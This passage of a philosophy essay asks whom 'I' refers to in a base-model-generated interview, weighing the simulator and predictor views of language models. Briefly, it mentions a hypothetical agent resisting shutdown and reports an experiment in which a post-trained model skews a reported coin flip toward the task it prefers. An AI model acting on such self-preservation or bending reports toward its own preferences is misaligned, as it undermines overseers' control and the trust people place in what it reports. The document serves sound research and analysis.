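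The same problem arises without a machine. If the interview had been a real broadcast and someone had typed it up from a recording, the typist would have produced every "I" on the page, so under the rule every "I" would refer to the typist. In the table, the rule matches people's understanding only when Ana speaks for herself.

A defender could reply that a typist copies words without uttering them, and that "I" refers to the one who utters it. This is closer to Kaplan's rule, which concerns the agent of the context rather than whoever makes the marks. But then showing that the generator produced Ben's line is no longer enough to show that "I" refers to the generator. Briciu describes utterances as communicative acts that carry out a speaker's intentions. If he is right, the generator must perform such acts to be the agent, and a model that only produces text is in the same position as the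 person who made the stop sign.

Kaplan's exception for quotation is another reason to doubt that "I" refers to the generator. A turn in a transcript works like a direct quotation, so even if the generator were a speaker in the full sense, it would be quoting Ben's "I", not using the word for itself. Kaplan's theory therefore doesn't imply that "I" refers to the generator, although a quick reading of "I refers to the speaker" might suggest it.

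### The intention rule

A rule in the spirit of Predelli, with Bianchi's restriction, is that "I" refers to whoever the person using the words means, provided that the audience can recognise this intention. The rule gives the expected answer in every row of the table. For example, the secretary means the employer, and readers can recognise this because the note is on the employer's door.

To apply the rule to Ben's line, we need someone with intentions. One candidate is the person who typed the opening of the interview and ran the program. They put "BEN:" at the end of the text, presumably so that the next words would be Ben's. They didn't know what those words would be, but this may not matter. If an employer tells a secretary, "Write something polite for my door," the "I" on the note refers to the employer, even though the employer hasn't seen it.

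This becomes less convincing as the text grows. Suppose two pages later the model adds "CALLER:" and then "I'm allergic to bees." Nobody planned a caller. The person may have left the program running and may never read the result. We could say that they intended every "I" to refer to whoever its label named, whatever the labels turned out to be, but that intention is very general, and it is mostly the label that determines whom "I" refers to. Someone could also supply an intention afterwards, for example by using the interview in a radio play, just as an officer uses a sign that someone else painted.

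Otherwise, the only candidate is the model. People disagree about whether a base model has intentions, and about whether an "I" produced without intention refers to anything.

### The convention rule

Under the last rule, which draws on Corazza and his colleagues and on Michaelson, "I" refers to whoever the conventions for that kind of text assign as the agent. In a transcript, this is the speaker named by the label, so Ben's "I" refers to Ben and both of Ana's refer to Ana, no matter which of the three a person typed. In a forum thread, the username above the post identifies the agent, and in a play script, the character's name does. The caller's "I" likewise refers to the caller, although nobody planned to include a caller.

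None of these philosophers discusses generated transcripts, so this extends their views. Michaelson might not accept all of it, since he prefers to explain cases of pretence without changing the rules of reference, and a play script plausibly involves pretence.

In ordinary human cases, the convention rule and the intention rule usually agree, but they can disagree when someone makes a mistake. Suppose the lecturer means to put "I am not here now" on his own door but sticks it on his neighbour's by mistake. Under the intention rule, restricted or not, "I" can't refer to the neighbour, because he never meant it to. Under the convention rule, it does refer to her, and the note is false if she is at her desk. I don't think intuitions about this case are firm enough to decide between the rules. With a base model, the disagreement extends beyond rare accidents, because there may be no intention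 to compare with the convention.

Bianchi raises the difficulty that people understood answering machine messages before there were any conventions for them. Interviews written by language models are also new, but the convention they need is the one for transcripts, which is old. Readers have long experience of names followed by colons, and they can apply it without knowing how the text was made. Michaelson's account of how conventions last also fits, because anyone who began reading "I" in generated interviews as the model would lose track of the conversation almost at once.

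The objection that a convention only operates when someone uses it is harder to answer. Briciu considers a note that the wind blows off an office door and somebody finds years later, miles away. He says its writer has not uttered anything there. Similarly, if the wind blew the note against another door, we would hardly take it to mean that whoever works inside is away. If a generated transcript is like that, "BEN:" only looks like a label. But the comparison seems unfair. The wind doesn't respond to what is on the door, whereas a base model puts "I have never owned a hive" after "BEN:" and not after "ANA:" because it has learned from people who follow the convention. That may or may not be enough to count as following the convention.

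Even if the convention applies, it only determines who "I" should refer to, and there may be no such person. Ciecierski describes a man who sees students knocking at the office next to his and pins a note to its door that reads "I am not in the office." Nobody has ever used that office. The students know that "I" should refer to the occupant, but there isn't one. In the same way, the label "BEN:" indicates that "I" should refer to Ben, but whether it does depends on whether a character is the kind of thing a word can refer to.

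## Does "I" refer to the character being voiced?

Ben's "I" can refer to Ben only if he is distinct from the model that wrote his line and exists in some sense. The simulator view clearly distinguishes characters from the model, but it provides much less guidance on whether characters exist.

### The rules and the glider

The view comes mainly from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer who goes by janus. GPT-3 would argue either side of a dispute depending on its prompt, which didn't fit the common descriptions of it at the time as an agent with goals or an oracle that answers questions. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and says that no simulacrum is the algorithm itself.

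One of its analogies is a student who gets an exam question wrong. Nobody says that the laws of physics got it wrong, although the student's brain follows those laws, as does the brain of another student who got it right.

Another example is Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Under these rules, a pattern of five live cells called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The glider is distinct from the rules, which don't move. Two gliders on one grid are two things, even though the same rules produce both.

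In the beekeeping interview, the model corresponds to the rules, and Ana and Ben correspond to two gliders. Something can be true of Ana without being true of Ben or the model. Like gliders, the characters can also disappear easily, since a change of scene is enough to remove them.

One might still suspect that behind the characters is an agent that simply likes role-playing. janus replies that such an agent should act on its preference, for example by steering towards text that is easy to predict or by resisting shutdown. Training gives a base model no reason to do either, because it isn't scored on the consequences of its output. This argument only covers what training rewards, so it can't rule out a network that picks up a goal by accident, and the essay leaves that question open.

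### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model sometimes infers roughly what the writer and the people mentioned in the text believe and want, then uses this information to predict the next words.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article was a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them without any information about who had written each one.

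Of the articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

Andreas says that when a model is trained on text by people who disagree, beliefs belong only to the individual agents the model is representing at the time. It would therefore be pointless to ask which of the disputed statements this network believed. Likewise, the model behind the interview doesn't need a single history with bees that fits both Ana and Ben.

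The encyclopedia is simpler than an interview because each article had only one author. Andreas also gives an example with two people. GPT-3 continues a story in which Syd has eaten Lou's lunch from the office freezer, and in the continuation Syd refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. But that version of GPT-3 had some training in following instructions, so it wasn't a pure base model.

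### Authors and operating systems

Shanahan and colleagues, who say that the base model is their subject, describe the same view in terms of role play. The characters exist only while the simulator runs. The simulator itself has no beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions", and no authentic voice that would come through if the characters stopped talking. They prefer the comparison with improvised theatre to that with a scripted play, because the model doesn't settle on a character in advance. (What "I" refers to while the speaker is still undecided is a question for later.)

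Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author, and illustrate this with a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about David's beliefs and goals, and riskier to talk about the model's.

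If the model is like an author, "I" wouldn't refer to it, just as "me" in "Call me Ishmael" doesn't refer to Herman Melville. But Melville could also write a letter and use "I" for himself, and a base model probably can't do anything similar.

Marks and colleagues make another comparison that avoids this problem. In their "operating system" picture, the model is a neutral simulation engine, and the characters are people inside the simulation. Any goals belong to the characters, and the engine controls them only in the sense that the laws of physics control us. Marks and colleagues say people usually think of base models this way, and they set aside the more extreme idea that even a base model is an agent using its predictions for its own ends. They are unsure how well the picture fits post-trained models.

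One of their experiments compares the post-trained model with the base model. In a message they wrote, a human user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes one task, working out a probability with dice, and dislikes the other, writing a script for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. The post-trained model continued with the side that led to the dice task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over 50 versions, including some with heads and tails swapped, it kept favouring the task it liked, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

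The coin result is part of the human's turn, so in the post-trained model, the assistant's preferences affected another speaker's line. The base model didn't show this effect. However, the researchers chose the tasks to match the post-trained model's preferences, so they could have missed preferences that only the base model had.

### The argument for the character

We can now set out the argument that Ben's "I" refers to Ben.

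1. The label and content of a turn determine who the turn presents as speaking.
2. In a turn, "I" refers to whoever the turn presents as speaking.
3. The turn "BEN: I have never owned a hive" presents Ben as speaking.
4. Therefore, the "I" in this turn refers to Ben.

The second premise is the convention rule for transcripts. None of the premises mentions a language model, so the argument would work equally well if a person had made up the whole interview. The simulator view supports it by weakening the model's claim to be the speaker. If the model has no voice of its own, Ben's turn isn't a disguised statement by the model about itself. (The view that the model only forecasts text comes next.)

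The first premise mentions content as well as labels because labels can be missing or wrong. BlenderBot's guest, who announced "I am your thief!", is probably still the guest, since people can say false and even absurd things about themselves. But sometimes the content leads readers to reject a label. In the First Folio text of *The Tempest*, Miranda tells Caliban, "I pitied thee, took pains to make thee speak." Many later editors thought the speech too harsh for her and gave it to her father, Prospero, changing only the label so that "I" referred to him.

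The argument explains why the interview makes sense. Ana says she bought a hive in 1994, and Ben says he has never owned one. They would contradict each other if both were talking about the model, but they don't because each is talking about a different person. If Ben mentions his own hives two pages later, however, readers will notice the contradiction, because the same person has said both things.

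This reading also explains how "I" fits with the other words in the conversation. When the host asks Ben, "Then why are you here?", "you" refers to Ben, who has just said "I". Ana's reply, "I invited Ben," is about him too. If Ben's "I" referred to the model, the host would be asking him to explain a remark the model had made about itself.

When people read the line and are asked who has never owned a hive, they say "Ben". They don't need to think about the model, and finding out that a model wrote the interview doesn't change their answer.

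This is good evidence about how people understand the interview. It doesn't settle whether "I" literally refers to Ben, because readers can follow a story even when the people in it don't exist.

### Ben doesn't exist

Someone made Ben up because the interview needed a second guest. In Kaplan's theory, "I" refers to the agent of the context, so if there is no Ben, it refers to nothing. The second premise then establishes only whom "I" would refer to if Ben existed, much as the note on the empty office would refer to an occupant if there were one.

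The objection could undermine the whole argument when the speakers are invented. It doesn't apply in the same way when a transcript's labels name real people, a case that raises separate problems.

Philosophers have a similar problem with characters in novels. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) list the main positions. Fictional characters may not exist at all. They may be things people create, or abstract objects of some other kind. They may be possible people who never became actual, or nonexistent objects that we can still talk about.

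Saying that "I" refers to a possible person doesn't help much, because countless possible men called Ben have never owned a hive, and the interview doesn't determine which one is speaking. The more promising replies are that "I" refers to Ben only within a pretence, that Ben is a created figure, and that Ben is a simulated entity realised by the computation.

### Reference within a pretence

According to this reply, Ben doesn't exist, but readers pretend that the transcript records a real broadcast. Within that pretence, "I" refers to Ben as it would in any interview. Connolly's account of answering machines works similarly, and Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) applies make-believe to conversations with machines.

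The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gives an example close to ours, reported in Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. He imagines giving a model the opening "The following is a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan". The model writes lines for both, and nobody thinks it has created two conscious people. Chiang thinks that if we replace them with a user and a helpful chatbot, and a person types the user's lines, the chatbot is exactly as fictional as Caesar and Khan were. He is arguing against the claim that chatbots are conscious, but a supporter of the pretence reply would describe chatbots' use of "I" in much the same way.

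This reply assumes the least, since only readers and a text have to exist, but its conclusion is weaker. "I" refers to Ben *in the interview*, just as Holmes lives in Baker Street *in the stories*. Outside the interview it refers to nobody, so anyone who holds this view has to agree to that extent with those who say that "I" refers to nothing.

Somebody also has to do the pretending. If nobody reads the program's output, no reader can pretend, and on the simulator view the model can't either because it has no attitudes of its own. The best answer is probably that the transcript is an invitation to pretend for anyone who reads it, as an unread novel is. But a novelist intends that invitation, whereas here it would have to come from the conventions for transcripts alone.

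The pretence reply has more difficulty with things we say about Ben when we aren't pretending. "Ben is a less convincing guest than Ana" could be a serious criticism of the model's writing. "Ben was invented in an afternoon" is false within the interview and true only outside it. Both sentences seem to be about Ben, so the pretence reply still has to explain them.

### Ben as a created figure

If Ben is a created figure, those two sentences mean what they seem to mean. "Tolkien created Frodo" is true, so there is something that Tolkien created. It is an abstract thing, like a novel or a law, rather than a hobbit with a house and a garden, and it began to exist when Tolkien made it up. Ben began to exist in the same way.

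Treating characters as abstract things works well for what critics say about Ben but less well for what Ben says about himself. Abstract things can't own hives, so "I have never owned a hive" is true of Ben, but for the same trivial reason that it would be true of the model. Worse, Ana's "I bought my first hive in 1994" is false, since abstract things can't buy hives either.

To avoid this, a supporter has to separate the properties a figure really has from those the text gives it. Ben really is invented and rather thinly drawn, but he is a man without a hive only according to the text. The distinction is reasonable, since people who talk about novels constantly switch between the two without getting confused. But then nearly everything the speakers say in the interview is true only according to the text, which is very close to saying that it is true in the interview.

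A supporter also has to say who created Ben. The person who typed his label plausibly did. But nobody meant to create the caller who is allergic to bees, whose label the model added two pages later. Either figures can come into existence without anyone intending them, or readers create them by reading. Yury Tynyanov's story "Lieutenant Kijé" illustrates how the first could happen. A clerk's copying error adds a non-existent officer to the army's records, and the army then exiles, promotes and buries him. Later turns can similarly treat the caller as an existing person, when the host asks about the allergy and Ana offers advice.

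It is also unclear how many Bens there are. If we run the program twice from "BEN:", he may have no hives in one interview and forty in the other. We could say that this is one figure with two incompatible histories, like a character who changes between drafts, or two figures with the same name. The theory of created figures doesn't settle which is right, but anyone who thinks that "I" refers to such a figure eventually has to choose.

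### Ben as a simulated entity

The last reply is that Ben is real in roughly the way that a glider is real. The computation produces something that behaves like a man but isn't one, and "I" refers to that thing.

The simulator view makes this reply tempting but doesn't require it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that one can read the view as denying that there are any individuals here. On that reading, there is only a model, which is very unlike an individual, and some short-lived products of role play. Shanahan and colleagues decline to say whether the network explicitly represents its simulacra.

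Keeling and Street go further, arguing that it is at least plausible that the characters people meet in conversations with language models exist and have minds, though they don't claim that the characters are conscious. They use a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than listing every detail of the thing it appears in. In the Game of Life, for example, it is quicker to say that a glider is heading for the corner than to list the state of every cell at every step. Similarly, a user who wants to predict whether a character will apologise can consider what the character believes and wants, because working through the billions of multiplications in the network would be impractical.

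The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that users project these lasting characters onto the text. He notes that ten replies in one conversation may come from ten different data centres, so no single machine is there throughout to be the character. Keeling and Street reply that the character is a pattern in the conversation, not something inside any of the machines. They argue that it continues as long as whichever model comes next can carry it on from the text.

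Not every character counts as real under their test. In one of their examples, Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a long-winded bard. We can predict the game quite well by thinking about what the queen wants, but we can do at least as well by thinking about Roberta, and then we can also understand what is happening when she breaks off to argue about the rules. Roberta's and Callum's minds are enough to explain the game, so the queen doesn't count as having a separate mind.

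Keeling and Street think nobody is in Roberta's position when a chatbot voices a character, because the model has no unified psychology apart from the characters. On their view, the character therefore still has a mind. If they are right, the case for attributing minds to simulacra is stronger when the simulator has less of a psychology of its own.

Ben fits this account less well than a chatbot does. Keeling and Street say that a character becomes actual only in a conversation between a model and a user or another model, whereas one base model wrote our interview. Perhaps Ana's turns can count as the other party's, since the model writes Ben's next line in response to them, but Keeling and Street don't say this. They also doubt that their account covers very simple characters. If a user types "You are a pirate" and the model starts saying "Arr", the instruction and the model's training can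 explain this without a pirate's mind. After one sentence, Ben is an even simpler character than the pirate, though this doubt would be weaker if he stayed consistent for thirty pages.

The Dungeons & Dragons example may also work against him. Suppose the text is a play instead of an interview. The simplest way to predict it may be to think about an implied playwright who wants Ben to be the comic outsider. *Simulators* mentions a "virtual author" of this kind, who has intentions separate from the characters'. The playwright is also simulated, but is now in Roberta's position, and Ben is in the queen's. In a transcript of a radio interview, the implied author is only someone typing up a recording, so to predict Ben's answer we have to think about Ben. Then Ben's mind could be real in the interview and not in the play, even if the same model had written identical lines for him in both. I find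 this hard to accept, though a committed supporter might not mind.

Another difficulty is that the text can contradict itself. In one of the GPT-3 samples quoted by Andreas, the narrator has never eaten grilled cheese before her mother's death, but two sentences later she remembers her mother always making it for her as a child. On the pretence reply, she is a confused narrator, and "I" refers to her within the story as usual. On the pattern reply, it's not clear that any set of beliefs helps us predict what she says, and if none does, there may be no character for "I" to refer to. Whether "I" refers would then depend partly on how good the model is.

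### How real could a simulated speaker be?

Shanahan's later papers suggest what a stronger version of the third reply would need. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he imagines agents with bodies in a virtual world who behave convincingly like humans. He says that if the mechanisms behind their mimicry turned out to be functionally equivalent to those in human brains, there would no longer be a difference between role play and the real thing. It would then be hard to deny that a simulated speaker could refer to himself.

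Nobody has found anything like this for a guest in a base model's interview. As far as the evidence shows, the network reassembles the relevant information about Ben from the text at each of his turns, which isn't much like having a memory. Shanahan is also cautious about systems that only exchange text, because he thinks talk of consciousness gets its meaning from sharing a world with other embodied beings.

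Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks what "I" refers to when a chatbot uses it. He thinks there doesn't have to be one right answer, and people can move between several uses of the word as the context requires. If we tie a self to a single conversation, he points out, that self is a piece of text together with a program, so anyone can copy it, edit it or merge it with another.

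If Ben is a simulated entity of this kind, we can duplicate him by copying the interview into a second window. One copy might then take up beekeeping while the other goes home. Both remember being asked why they came, and neither has a better claim to be the original. A supporter of the third reply has to accept that "I" can refer to something that divides this easily.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that we are talking to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. That suits a chatbot, which is the only character the model voices in its conversation. The host, Ana and Ben share one conversation, so we would need something else to tell them apart, and the obvious candidate is the speaker label.

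Even if "I" refers to a simulated Ana, her first sentence isn't literally true, because no pattern in a language model bought a hive in 1994. We still have to understand the purchase, the hive and the year as part of the interview, and the pretence reply lets us do that without assuming that a simulated Ana exists.

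## Does the predictor view give a different answer?

On the predictor view, Ben's line is only a forecast of how a document like this one would continue, and the base model isn't playing a character.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues for this view by distinguishing making something up from predicting what someone else will make up. A person inventing nonsense words can say "mongo" and can't be wrong. A mind that gives "mongo" a 20% probability beforehand has to know a great deal about that person. Such a mind could also play the person on stage, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes itself. So Ben could tell the host that bees have eight legs even if the network that produced the line encodes the right number.

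*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact version of this view. It compares the collection of training data to a camera pointed at the world. People write, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers gather and filter it. The model predicts what this camera will show. It infers hidden facts from the text so far, such as who is writing and when, and uses them to predict the next words. A prompt therefore works like an observation, and the model samples from a counterfactual world in which those words got into the training data.

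On the predictor view, the probability the model gives to "I have never owned a hive" in Ben's turn is roughly its estimate of the share of documents starting with the same few lines that continue with that sentence. The share is taken over all such documents that could have ended up in the training data, each weighted by how likely it is.

### The forecast and the draw

Strictly, the forecast is the list of probabilities. Ben's sentence is a random draw from it, and the model gave that sentence only about 1 chance in 4,800, so it would be odd to say the model expected it. Imagine a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30%, then uses a random number to decide whether to write "It rained" in a made-up diary for tomorrow. The entry is an example of how tomorrow might go.

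A model can predict text well and still generate it badly. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a 2023 critique of the simulator view, describes a model altered to include a junk token that never occurs in real text. The altered model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step until it appears, and then writes nothing else. On real documents, the change adds only about 0.01 to the penalty at each position, because it takes just 1% away from the other tokens. But a continuation of 1,000 tokens will contain the junk token with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%.

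Ordinary mistakes have a similar but milder effect. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes ChatGPT writing during a chess game that the queen had been captured when it hadn't, and then continuing as if it had. A base model would have the same difficulty with our interview if a bad sample made Ana say that she had never kept bees, because it would then have to predict the rest of an interview in which she had said so.

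### The woman who is about to resign

Suppose a man watching a meeting whispers, "Next she will say 'I resign.'" The "I" refers to the woman, so he has not announced his own resignation. It still refers to her if he is wrong and she asks for a pay rise instead.

The predictor view gives a stronger reason than the simulator view to reject the generator as the referent. The argument from simulation relied on the idea that a base model has no voice of its own. The man in the meeting has a voice, beliefs and a job he could resign from, yet "I" in his forecast still doesn't refer to him. So even if base models turned out to have beliefs and intentions, it wouldn't follow that Ben's "I" refers to the model.

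An obvious objection to the predictor view is that the model just writes the next line, without putting "Next he will say" before it. *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay, emphasizes this difference between models and people. When a person predicts what someone else will say, the prediction stays in his head, and saying the words himself is a separate act that he has to want to do. Training a base model on text where the next letter is "a" directly makes it more likely to output "a" in that context, without any wish to imitate anyone. A base model therefore uses the same output for predicting and for speaking, and nothing in that output marks a line as a prediction.

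But people can also tell who "I" refers to without the mark. A theatregoer who knows *Hamlet* might whisper "I am dead, Horatio" a second before the actor does. Her neighbour will understand that "I" means Hamlet, because the setting makes it clear whose line it is. In the interview, the label "BEN:" makes this clear.

### Whom is the forecast about?

The comparison is imperfect. In the meeting, a real woman is about to speak, but nobody ever recorded the beekeeping interview, so there is no next line for the forecast to match.

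If a person pastes in the first half of a real broadcast, the second half exists, and we can check the forecast against it. "I" then concerns the guest who was in the studio, just as it concerns the woman in the meeting. Our interview has no real second half to check the forecast against.

If we take the talk of counterfactual worlds literally, "I" could refer to a guest called Ben in a world where the interview took place. But this has the earlier problem that there are far too many possible Bens. Hubinger and colleagues also say that these worlds are part of the model's expectations, not real alternatives to ours. Those expectations depend on what information the model has. In one of their examples, a model with little information about Hubinger is given a report that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, and it may infer that he has gone home to his family. A model with the information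 that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there was an earthquake. If "I" referred to whichever Ben fits the model's expectations, it could refer to different people when two models write the same sentence after the same label.

It seems better to say that the forecast is about no one in particular. A bank manager training a new clerk might say, "The next caller will say 'I've lost my card,'" without having anyone in mind. If a customer then calls and says it, "I" refers to that customer. If no one calls that afternoon, the forecast was about nobody, but the clerk still understood it.

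In Kaplan's terms, the forecast gives "I" a character, the rule that it refers to the speaker, but no single content, because each document that fits the opening would supply its own person as the speaker. Within any one document, the man who says "I have never owned a hive" is the man the host addresses when she asks, "Then why are you here?" This comes close to the claim that generated text has no speaker, but "I" still refers, in each document, to whoever occupies Ben's place.

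*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* describes the model's output in much the same way. It argues that a base model predicts the next words rather than simulating one character speaking, and that this prediction implicitly involves a range of characters who might be speaking and what each of them would say.

### Who wrote the document?

The spread covers writers as well as speakers. For the story about Linda's job reference, Marks and colleagues note that the model needs to represent the beliefs and intentions of the story's author as well as Linda and David. This implied author is the person who, as the text suggests, wrote or transcribed the whole document. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that simulating one writer at a time would be enough for a capable model, because what people write depends so much on what is going on around them.

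The opening of the beekeeping interview could come from a word-for-word transcript of a broadcast, a scene in a novel, or a transcript in which someone has shortened and tidied what the guests said. The numbers below are invented, but they agree with the earlier figure of 1 in 4,800 for Ben's sentence.

| Kind of document | Probability before Ben's line | Chance of the line in such a document | Probability after it |
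| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-for-word broadcast | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 33.6% |
| Scene in a novel | 20% | 1 in 1,560 | 61.6% |
| Tidied record | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% |

The line is more likely in a novel because a novelist might choose to put a man with no bees on a programme about bees. We calculated the last column using Bayes' rule, as we did when working out who had said an unlabelled line.

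Ben's status depends on the row, though the label and the "I" look identical in all three. In the broadcast, he is a real man who said exactly these words. In the novel, he exists only in the story. In the tidied record, he is a real man who perhaps said "Me? God, no, never had one," and the transcriber chose the sentence we read.

In this example, a single sentence has made a novel the most likely kind of document, at 61.6%, without changing anything about Ben. The percentages measure uncertainty about the kind of document, not how fictional Ben is. If the document were real, there would be a fact about which kind it was, but there is no such fact about ours unless the person running the program supplies one, for instance by typing "Chapter 4" at the top.

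A base model can identify a text's source with fairly high confidence without being able to identify its author. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* gives the example of a news story that opens with Senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, the essay estimates that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 assigned a probability of about 90% to the story being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model presumably couldn't identify which of the paper's writers wrote it or when it was published.

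The implied author can also use "I". Suppose the model writes "[I couldn't make out the next few words.]" between two of Ben's turns. Here "I" refers to the transcriber, who isn't one of the people in the studio, has no label, and hadn't appeared in the text before. If the model is forecasting a typed-up recording, it might well write notes like this, since real transcripts contain them.

There is some evidence that implied authors affect other indexicals. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that when they asked GPT-3.5 for text from a future date, it tended to use "today" for the present instead of the date they had given. We would expect this if the model was forecasting text that somebody had written now and set in the future. An earlier version also often classified newspaper articles as fake when they carried dates after 2022. This evidence is weak because the remark about "today" is anecdotal,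 the models had extra training after the base stage, and the classifications were erratic. For example, the same article could be classified as fake when dated 2050 and genuine when dated 2100.

### A review of a film that nobody made

One case does seem to separate the two views. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, a 2023 post, describes asking ChatGPT to review films that don't exist in the voices of fictional characters known for telling the truth, including Spock from *Star Trek*. ChatGPT wrote the reviews. The post argues that a faithful simulation of a truthful person would have admitted to never having heard of the film.

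This is easy to explain if the model is predicting review text. People rarely review films they haven't seen or ask for opinions on films that were never made, so in the training data a review nearly always follows a request for one. The model also made up a comparison between two imaginary websites, presumably because most website comparisons online are between sites that exist.

The word "hallucination" for such inventions fits the predictor view rather well. *Foom & Doom 2* suggests reading a base model's output as what the model thinks its input looks like. Similarly, a person who hallucinates mistakes something his own brain produced for something he perceives.

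Supporters of the simulator view can reply, as several commenters on the post do in some form, that the model may be simulating Spock in a world where the film was released and he has watched it. Spock is fictional, so it isn't clear why his world should have the same films as ours. One commenter points out that if someone asks what Spock would say about a book called *Warp Drives for Dummies*, we expect the writer to make up the book's contents. We would be disappointed if Spock said he didn't know it.

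I think the reply works, but it concedes most of the predictor view. To pick a world to simulate, the model has to predict what sort of text would follow a request like this one. A simulator that always picks the world that makes the text most typical will produce the same reviews as a forecaster. The example still rules out a cruder simulator view, in which the model places a character with fixed traits in the world as it is.

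The test is also limited because ChatGPT is a post-trained model and its user had asked for a review, so it may have been following instructions. In a closer test for a base model, the host would ask, "Ana, what did you think of Professor Lund's book on wintering?" when there is no such professor. The model would probably make Ana say something like "I loved it, though I disagreed about insulation," because radio hosts rarely ask guests about books that don't exist.

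On either view, the "I" in Ana's answer refers to Ana, if it refers to anyone. The views disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong. On the crude simulator view, Ana is an honest beekeeper who has just lied on the radio. On the predictor view, the model has predicted an interview from a world in which Lund wrote the book and Ana read it, so she isn't lying.

### Does training on prediction make a predictor?

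The argument so far has assumed that a base model is a predictor. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that Yudkowsky's essay shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about what the trained model is. Hubinger and colleagues are more careful and list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent with its own aims, before choosing to study the case in which the model is a predictor.

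*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes the same distinction. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. Similarly, training on prediction shaped the network, but this doesn't tell us what its computations are like. The essay cites research by Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents its position in the line as a point on a spiral in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating the spiral, which is nothing like a person guessing what a speaker will say next.

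That somewhat weakens the comparison with a human forecaster. We can still use the output as a forecast whatever the network does inside, just as we can use a barometer to forecast rain without supposing that it has beliefs about the weather. But we can no longer say that the model *means* its output as a forecast, so anyone who thinks that "I" gets its referent from somebody's intentions will need to find those intentions elsewhere.

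*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (April 2026) tested directly for predictor-like behaviour. If a model is only predicting a character, it should repeat mistakes it has learned to expect from that character, even when it has also learned that they are mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model, on about 20,000 invented documents. The documents described a false belief held by the assistant "Qwen3", for example about which molecules a certain enzyme needs, and made clear that the belief was false.

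The model did repeat such mistakes, more often when its instructions identified it as Qwen3 than when they identified it as Claude. The effect was moderate for harmless errors and much smaller for ones that could hurt a user, such as a mistake about when a toxic gas can form. When the researchers put some of the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it reported that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't assert it. They concluded that the model behaved somewhat like a predictor but was mostly well described as just being Qwen3.

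The researchers didn't test the base version of Qwen. They say that people typically view base models as predictors, and they treat this as the starting point that later training might change. If they are right, the gap between what a character believes and what the network encodes should be wider in a base model. When Ben says, "I'm sure bees have eight legs," the sentence would then correctly describe Ben in the interview, but not anything in the network that could be called a belief.

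### How far apart are the two views?

People who hold the two views often say they don't disagree much. In a comment under *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a researcher who worked on *Conditioning Predictive Models* says the difference from *Simulators* is mostly terminology. janus, quoted in a comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, defines simulation as repeated sampling from a model's predictions. On this definition, the probabilities for Ben's next word are a forecast, and the interview produced by repeated sampling is a simulation. Marks and colleagues likewise describe base models as predictive models that can simulate characters.

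Some people who prefer the word "simulator" also accept that a prompt leaves many possible speakers open. One commenter thinks of the model as simulating a range of possible worlds that narrows as the text adds detail. At the start of Ben's turn, simulating that range is hard to distinguish from forecasting.

The two views agree that the "I" in Ben's line should be interpreted through the speaker label, not as the model talking about itself. They also agree that Ana and Ben are different people in the interview.

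The simulator and predictor views differ over what "I" could refer to. The simulator view leaves room for a simulated Ben, a pattern in the computation that "I" might refer to. Forecasting what Ben will say doesn't require such a pattern. We can predict what the next caller to the bank will say without creating a caller, and the forecast can be just as good if nobody calls. A supporter of the predictor view could add that predicting Ben well enough would require something very like a simulation of him, but that would be a further claim about how the network makes its forecasts.

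The two views also differ on how much the kind of document matters. If Ben is a simulated entity, it shouldn't matter much whether his words belong to a broadcast or a novel, since the same pattern could produce them in either. On the predictor view it matters a great deal, because it determines whether the model is predicting what a man says for himself or lines that someone else made up for him.

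## Can "I" refer to nothing?

The predictor view leaves Ben's "I" with a rule for finding its referent and perhaps nobody for the rule to find. Some philosophers go further and deny that a language model's output means anything. Others have argued that "I" never refers, even when a living person says it. Someone who says that Ben's "I" refers to nothing could have any of these claims in mind:

- The text has no meaning. An ant crawling over sand might happen to leave a trail in the shape of "I have never owned a hive". The trail isn't a sentence, so no part of it refers to anything.
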